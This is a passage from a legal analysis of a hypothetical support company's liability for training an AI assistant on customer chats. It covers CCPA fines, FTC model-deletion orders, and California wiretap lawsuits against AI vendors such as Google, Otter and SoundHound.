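| The whole project | $2,663 | $2,663 |
| Each of 13 training runs | $34,619 | $34,619 |
| Each person | $125 million | $1.07 billion |
| Each chat | $133 million | $32 billion |

Every figure would triple if the company were found to have acted intentionally, which is another reason to keep a written record of why it considered the purpose compatible.

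Counting violations by the number of people affected has the best support. In 1973 the California Supreme Court ruled on a case against a company that used misleading claims to sell encyclopaedias door to door. It held that the number of violations under the state's consumer protection statutes depended on the number of people who heard the claims, not on the number of claims. CalPrivacy took a similar approach with Honda, attributing $382,500 of the fine to 153 people whose requests Honda had mishandled. That was $2,500 each, the full rate before the adjustment.

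Regulators could realistically fine the company at the full rate for 153 people but not for 47,000. Its yearly revenue is $60 million, and a court would have to consider whether a fine of twice that amount was unconstitutionally excessive. The Act also requires regulators to consider a business's good-faith cooperation, and CalPrivacy considered ability to pay in the Filson case.

Actual settlements are a better guide to the likely fine. GM paid $12.75 million in a case that covered hundreds of thousands of people, which is at most about $64 each. At that rate, the support company would owe about $3 million for 47,000 people, or 5% of its yearly revenue. If it trained on the chats of all 400,000 users, it would owe about $25.5 million. The comparison probably overstates the risk, because GM sold the data and misled its customers, but a smaller training set reduces the possible fine as well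 as the harm from a leak.

### What could change the picture

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy) began auditing businesses in July 2026. It had planned a new Audits Division, headed by its first Chief Privacy Auditor, to support its investigators. Its regulations allow it to audit a business whose processing poses a significant risk to privacy, with or without warning, and without waiting for a complaint. An auditor could ask the support company for its training exports and its list of runs, which no outsider would otherwise see.

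Risk assessments could work similarly when a business has to write one, because either office can demand the full report. If the company's assessment describes 50,000 masked chats but its servers hold an unmasked export of 250,000, the regulator can use the mismatch as evidence without reconstructing any training run.

SB 923 may produce more complaints because it extends the right to delete to businesses that people have never dealt with. Some people will dispute refusals, and complaints can lead to cases, as one did against Tractor Supply. If a developer refused to remove someone from purchased training data, regulators would have a named person, a dated request and a written reason, which they lack when nobody knows that the training took place.

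Changes in CalPrivacy's leadership make its next priorities harder to predict. Kemp is leaving after two years, as Smalley reported in November, and the agency has an acting head of enforcement.

Congress could also override parts of the law. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI regulations for ten years. CalPrivacy opposed the ban because it would have blocked the rules on automated decisions, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The House text made an exception for general laws that treat AI like comparable technology, so the purpose rule might have remained enforceable, but AB 1008's clause on AI systems would have been more likely to be blocked.

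A general federal privacy statute would threaten the CCPA more than a federal ban on state AI laws would. The American Privacy Rights Act, a 2024 bill backed by leaders in both parties, would have replaced most state privacy laws, but the full House never voted on it. Any similar bill still pending will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Democrats won both houses in the November 2026 elections, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Congress could still override the CCPA, since Democratic senator Maria Cantwell helped write the 2024 proposal to do so. But California's Democrats have resisted earlier bills that would have weakened their state's law, and a new bill would also need the president's signature. The support company should therefore plan on the CCPA still applying to its first training runs.

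## Orders and lawsuits under other laws

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, has made companies destroy models built with data they should not have had. Private plaintiffs have sued companies that train on people's conversations, mostly under a 1967 California wiretapping law. These orders and lawsuits are the closest examples there are to a CCPA case about training.

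### What the FTC has made companies destroy

The first model deletion order came in 2019, and Lee (2025), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, counts at least nine more since then. Six of them show the range:

| Company | Alleged conduct | What it had to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Took Facebook profiles through an app that promised to collect nothing identifiable | The data, and any algorithms or equations that came from it |
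| Everalbum, 2021 | Said face recognition was off unless users chose it, but turned it on for everyone | Face data of users who had not consented, and any model developed with users' biometric data |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Collected children's data in a weight-loss app without parents' consent | Data without parental consent, and any model developed with the children's data |
| Edmodo, 2023 | Used schoolchildren's data without parents' consent | The data, and any model developed with it |
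| Ring, 2023 | Let hundreds of staff and contractors watch customers' home videos | Certain recordings and face data from before March 2018, and models developed with them |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Used face recognition on shoppers without guarding against false matches | Photos and videos of shoppers, and any model derived from them |

Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, justified these orders by writing that companies should not profit from data they collect illegally or from any algorithm they develop with it (quoted in Mintz's *Algorithmic Disgorgement*, 2024).

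Most of the orders cover models developed "in whole or in part" with the data, so they apply without proof that a model memorized any of it. Suppose 200 of the support company's 50,000 training chats came from shops whose contracts forbid training. Under the FTC's usual wording, the company would have to destroy the whole fine-tuned assistant because of 0.4% of its data. It could fine-tune a replacement within days, whereas a large developer would lose a model that took months to train. The severity of the remedy therefore depends more on how hard the model is to replace than on how serious the violation was. Lee adds that deletion hurts customers who did nothing wrong, such as the shops that rely on the assistant.

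Neither the FTC nor any of the six companies appears to have published proof that a model was destroyed. Companies report to the FTC on their compliance, but the public seldom sees the reports. Cambridge Analytica had closed more than a year before its order. Everalbum had shut its photo app and, renamed Paravision, told reporters that its latest model used no data from the app's customers. Edmodo had already stopped operating in the United States, and Rite Aid was bankrupt when it settled. Rite Aid had bought its software from two vendors, so it may have had no model of its own to destroy.

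The FTC secured three more of these orders in 2024 but has since become less keen on them. In 2026 it settled with the dating service OkCupid over allegedly deceptive handling of data without requiring any deletion, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*. The New York Times had reported in 2019 that the AI company Clarifai used OkCupid photographs to build a database of faces. On the day of the settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said that all options remained open but that "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem". The agency also withdrew an order against Rytr, an AI writing tool. Mondaq's *The FTC Walks Back Its Rytr Enforcement Action* describes this as a move away from banning AI capabilities over their potential for misuse.

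### Everalbum and California's storage example

Everalbum's conduct closely resembled that of the storage company in CalPrivacy's facial recognition example. In February 2017 Everalbum added a feature to its photo app, Ever, that grouped pictures by face. It then used customers' images and name tags to develop its own recognition technology. Customers outside Texas, Illinois, Washington State and the European Union could not switch the feature off until April 2019.

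The FTC's case depended on a false statement. From July 2018 the company's website said that it would not use face recognition unless the customer turned it on. California's rule is stricter in this respect, because a company can break it without lying. The storage company in California's example breaks the rule because its customers would not expect it to use their data that way.

Everalbum would also have had a better defence under the California rule than the storage company does, because it gave its customers a face-grouping feature. That defence would not have covered the face recognition technology it sold to other businesses.

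### Whether California could order a model destroyed

The CCPA lets CalPrivacy fine a business after a hearing and order it to stop violating the Act. The Attorney General can ask a court for civil penalties and an injunction, and can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, which allows a court to make the orders necessary to prevent an unfair practice. None of these provisions mentions destroying a model.

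The FTC's statute authorises orders to "cease and desist", and the FTC used that power in 2019 to order Cambridge Analytica to destroy algorithms. California's voters gave CalPrivacy the same power a year later, so regulators could argue that the phrase already covered such orders. No evidence suggests that voters or drafters had this in mind, but courts often read borrowed legal phrases in light of how others have used them.

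The purpose rule is a stronger argument because it covers keeping and using personal information as well as collecting it. If the support company's assistant can recite customers' phone numbers, the assistant contains personal information under AB 1008. If the training was also unlawful, the company keeps breaking the rule for as long as it has the model. To obey an order to stop, it would have to remove the information from the weights, and retraining is the most reliable way to do that.

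Businesses would answer that the violation was the training, which is over. They would argue that if tests find no personal details in the model, keeping it breaks no rule, and an order to destroy it would be a punishment that the Act does not list. They would add that the Act's right to delete covers information, and that its drafters could have included algorithms.

Businesses could also cite *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, in which the Supreme Court held in 2021 that the FTC could not recover money from a lender through its power to seek injunctions. The Court reasoned that an injunction concerns future conduct. The decision does not bind a California court interpreting a California statute, and an order to stop running a model would govern future conduct, unlike an order to give up past profits. But the decision would make a judge cautious about using an injunction to take away what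 a company gained.

The FTC's record is weaker support than its length suggests, because no company has contested such an order in court. Cambridge Analytica did not defend itself, and the other companies settled. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, three lawyers who advise companies on these orders, note that the FTC can often get a remedy through settlement that a court might refuse. Wilf-Townsend (2024), in *Ordering Model Deletion*, argues that the remedy is likely to be disproportionate and contrary to law in several important situations, including the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI.

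A California court could probably order a company to retrain or destroy a model that still contains personal information the company had no right to use. An order to destroy a model with no detectable personal details would be much harder to defend, though a court might uphold it if the company had deceived people to get the data. CalPrivacy and the Attorney General can avoid the question by requiring deletion in a settlement, as the Attorney General did with General Motors' driving data.

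### Why consumers do not bring the case themselves

Californians cannot sue under the CCPA merely because a business trained a model on their personal data. Section 1798.150 of the Civil Code lets people sue only when someone steals or discloses certain unencrypted details because a business failed to keep reasonable security. These details include a name together with a Social Security number, an account number and its access code, or medical information. Damages are $107 to $799 per person for each incident, or the actual loss if it is greater.

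Training matters to this right mainly because it creates more copies of personal data that a thief could take. If hackers stole an unmasked export that paired customers' names with their diagnoses, those customers might have a claim. A customer whose phone number the assistant repeated to a stranger would not have a claim, because phone numbers are not on the list.

The section also bars the use of the Act as the basis for a private lawsuit under any other law. Without that provision, a consumer could have sued under the Unfair Competition Law, which treats a violation of almost any other statute as unfair competition.

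Some federal judges in California have read section 1798.150 to cover disclosures that did not involve a hacker. In *Shah v. Capital One* (2025), the judge allowed a claim that a bank had disclosed customers' information through trackers on its website. A plaintiff could try the same argument against a company that sent medical chats to an AI vendor without permission. The claim would still have to concern security and disclosure, because section 1798.150 does not cover violations of the purpose rule.

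### Suits over training on conversations

Plaintiffs have instead sued under the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), which the legislature passed to stop wiretapping. Section 631 forbids intercepting a message in transit, section 632 forbids recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent, and section 632.7 covers calls on mobile and cordless phones. Even without actual damages, a successful plaintiff receives $5,000 per violation, or three times the damages if that is more.

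| Case | Product | Main claims | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ambriz v. Google* | Call-centre assistant | CIPA | Claims allowed in February 2025; new motion to dismiss pending in September 2026 |
| *Taylor v. ConverseNow* | Restaurant phone assistant | CIPA | Claims allowed, August 2025 |
| *Valencia v. Invoca* | Call analysis | CIPA | Claims allowed, November 2025 |
| *In re Otter.AI* | Meeting notetaker | CIPA, federal wiretap law, Illinois biometric law | Core claims allowed, August 2026 |
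| *Thele v. Google* | Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet | CIPA, other privacy laws | Dismissed in July 2026, then amended |
| *Khan v. Figma* | Design software | Contract and related claims | Sent to arbitration, May 2026 |
| *Thompson v. SoundHound AI* | Restaurant phone assistant | CIPA, unfair competition | Filed July 2026 |
| *Chamberlain v. Granola* | Meeting notetaker | CIPA, federal wiretap law, unfair competition | Filed July 2026 |

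*Ambriz* is the closest case to the support company's plan, because Google's product transcribes customer service calls and helps the representatives who answer them. A party to a conversation is not liable for eavesdropping on it, and courts extend this protection to a vendor that acts only as that party's tool. In June 2024 the judge dismissed the case on that ground, finding that Google was acting as Verizon's agent (Grande, 2024, *Google Ditches Wiretap Suit Over AI Customer Service Calls*).

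The plaintiffs amended their complaint, and the judge let it proceed in February 2025. Google argued that it did not train on the calls unless its business customers agreed. According to Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025), the judge considered this irrelevant because Google's "capability" to use the calls to improve its models was enough. Under this reading, a vendor can count as an eavesdropper even if it never trains on a call.

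*Taylor* and *Valencia* followed the same approach, but other judges require that the vendor actually use the data for itself. Aiello's *The Collapse of Capability Theory* contrasts *Ambriz* with *Popa v. Microsoft*, a later Ninth Circuit ruling that routine tracking on a website caused no actual harm. Plaintiffs in federal court must show a concrete injury, and a mere capability to misuse data may not be one.

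Google has since changed its defence and now argues that Home Depot, Uber, Discover and Verizon told callers that outside companies would record and use the calls, according to MLex's *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails* (2026). The argument could succeed, because consent defeats a CIPA claim. Lia (2026) reports in *Wiretapping Suit Meets Triple Defeat* that some judges still accept a privacy policy as consent early in a case.

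The *Otter* ruling matters more for training because it concerned Otter's alleged use of recordings, not just its ability to use them. Otter's software joins online meetings and transcribes them. The plaintiffs said it recorded them without their consent and used the recordings to train its models. Otter replied that it was only the meeting host's tool. According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), Judge Eumi Lee found it plausible that Otter used the conversations for its own commercial purposes, including developing models. She dismissed the computer-hacking claims and the claims of several plaintiffs who had not shown a reasonable expectation of privacy.

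According to Michigan Public (2025), Otter's privacy policy says that users give explicit permission for training by ticking a box. But the account holder ticks the box, and the others in the meeting may never see it. The support company has the same problem if it relies on a shop's agreement to cover the shop's customers.

The two suits filed in July 2026 also concern people who never chose the product. Thompson says she phoned a Chipotle restaurant and reached SoundHound's assistant, which took her name and card details and kept them to improve its models. She says she was told only that the call "will be recorded". *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes how her lawyers quote SoundHound's own privacy policy to show that it uses calls for its own purposes. The other suit concerns Granola, which captures sound from a user's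 computer without appearing in the meeting. The complaint alleges that Granola uses anonymised meeting data for training by default on some plans, and that only the account holder can refuse.

Google defeated the first version of *Thele* because the plaintiffs did not identify any personal information that Gemini had read. They also could not seek an injunction, since they could switch the features off. Federal wiretap law can be a weaker basis for a lawsuit than CIPA because it generally requires only one party's consent and exempts communication providers acting in the ordinary course of business. According to *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026), an Illinois judge applied that exemption in January 2026 to an AI phone service used by dental clinics, because the analysis was part of the service.

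No contract claim has led to a ruling on training. Raza Khan, a start-up founder, accused Figma of breaking its promises by training on files that customers had uploaded. The judge sent the dispute to arbitration because Khan had accepted Figma's terms of service, according to Bloomberg Law's *Startup Founder Must Arbitrate AI Training Claims Against Figma* (2026). Such an arbitration clause keeps customers out of court but usually does not bind people who never accepted the terms, which is one reason lawyers now look for plaintiffs like Thompson who never had an account. To bring an unfair competition claim, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property.

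Outsiders also have trouble finding out whether training took place. In January 2025 a LinkedIn customer sued the company, alleging that it had disclosed private messages to train AI, and dropped the case nine days later after LinkedIn produced evidence that it had not done so.

### What SB 690 changes

Senate Bill 690, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, lets only the Attorney General bring claims about websites or apps under section 638.51 of CIPA. That section restricts pen registers, devices that record who is communicating with whom but not what they say. Lawyers had filed thousands of suits arguing that ordinary website trackers are pen registers, according to Jones Day's *Legislature and Appellate Court Bring Clarity to California Invasion of Privacy Act* (2026). The change also applies to pending claims in suits that began within two years before the new law takes effect,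 according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 690* (2026).

The first version of the bill would also have protected any technology used for "a commercial business purpose" from claims under sections 631, 632 and 632.7, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *SB 690 Amended* (2026). Most of the suits over training would then have lost their main claim. Nixon Peabody's *California Legislature Passes SB 690* (2026) notes that the final law leaves those three sections unchanged, so the Fresno woman can still sue over the contents of her chat, though she can no longer sue over a tracker that logged her internet address.

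### What the cases predict for the CCPA

The wiretap suits suggest that judges will treat training as something a company does for its own benefit, even if its clients also get a better product. A regulator could use that reasoning against a vendor that calls itself a service provider. But CIPA has no equivalent of the CCPA rule that lets a service provider improve its services with a client's data. The support company's AI vendor could therefore comply with the CCPA and still face a wiretap claim over the same chats.

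A smaller training set reduces the possible CCPA fine, but under the capability approach it doesn't reduce liability under CIPA, because the company was able to use every chat it received. One violation for each of its 400,000 Californian users would come to $2 billion under CIPA, although people generally have only a year to sue. A clear notice beside the chat window would help under both laws.

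The Attorney General and CalPrivacy would not face the difficulty that defeated *Thele*, because they do not have to show that anyone suffered harm. The wiretap rulings, however, offer little guidance on the purpose rule. The courts decided only whether the plaintiffs' allegations, if true, were enough for the cases to continue, and none considered whether training was compatible with the reason people had spoken.

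The FTC's orders are a better guide to how a CCPA training case might end than to who would win it. A settlement could borrow their wording and require a company to delete the chats, destroy the model and report to the regulator. But most of those orders followed a broken promise or the unlawful collection of children's data. A company that had been honest about training, and disputed only whether training was compatible with the purpose for which it collected the data, would have a stronger reason to fight, especially if its model was expensive. The support company would probably settle, because it could replace its assistant in days. California's first model deletion order is therefore more likely to come from a small company's settlement than from a judgment, and a settlement would not decide how far the regulators' power extends.
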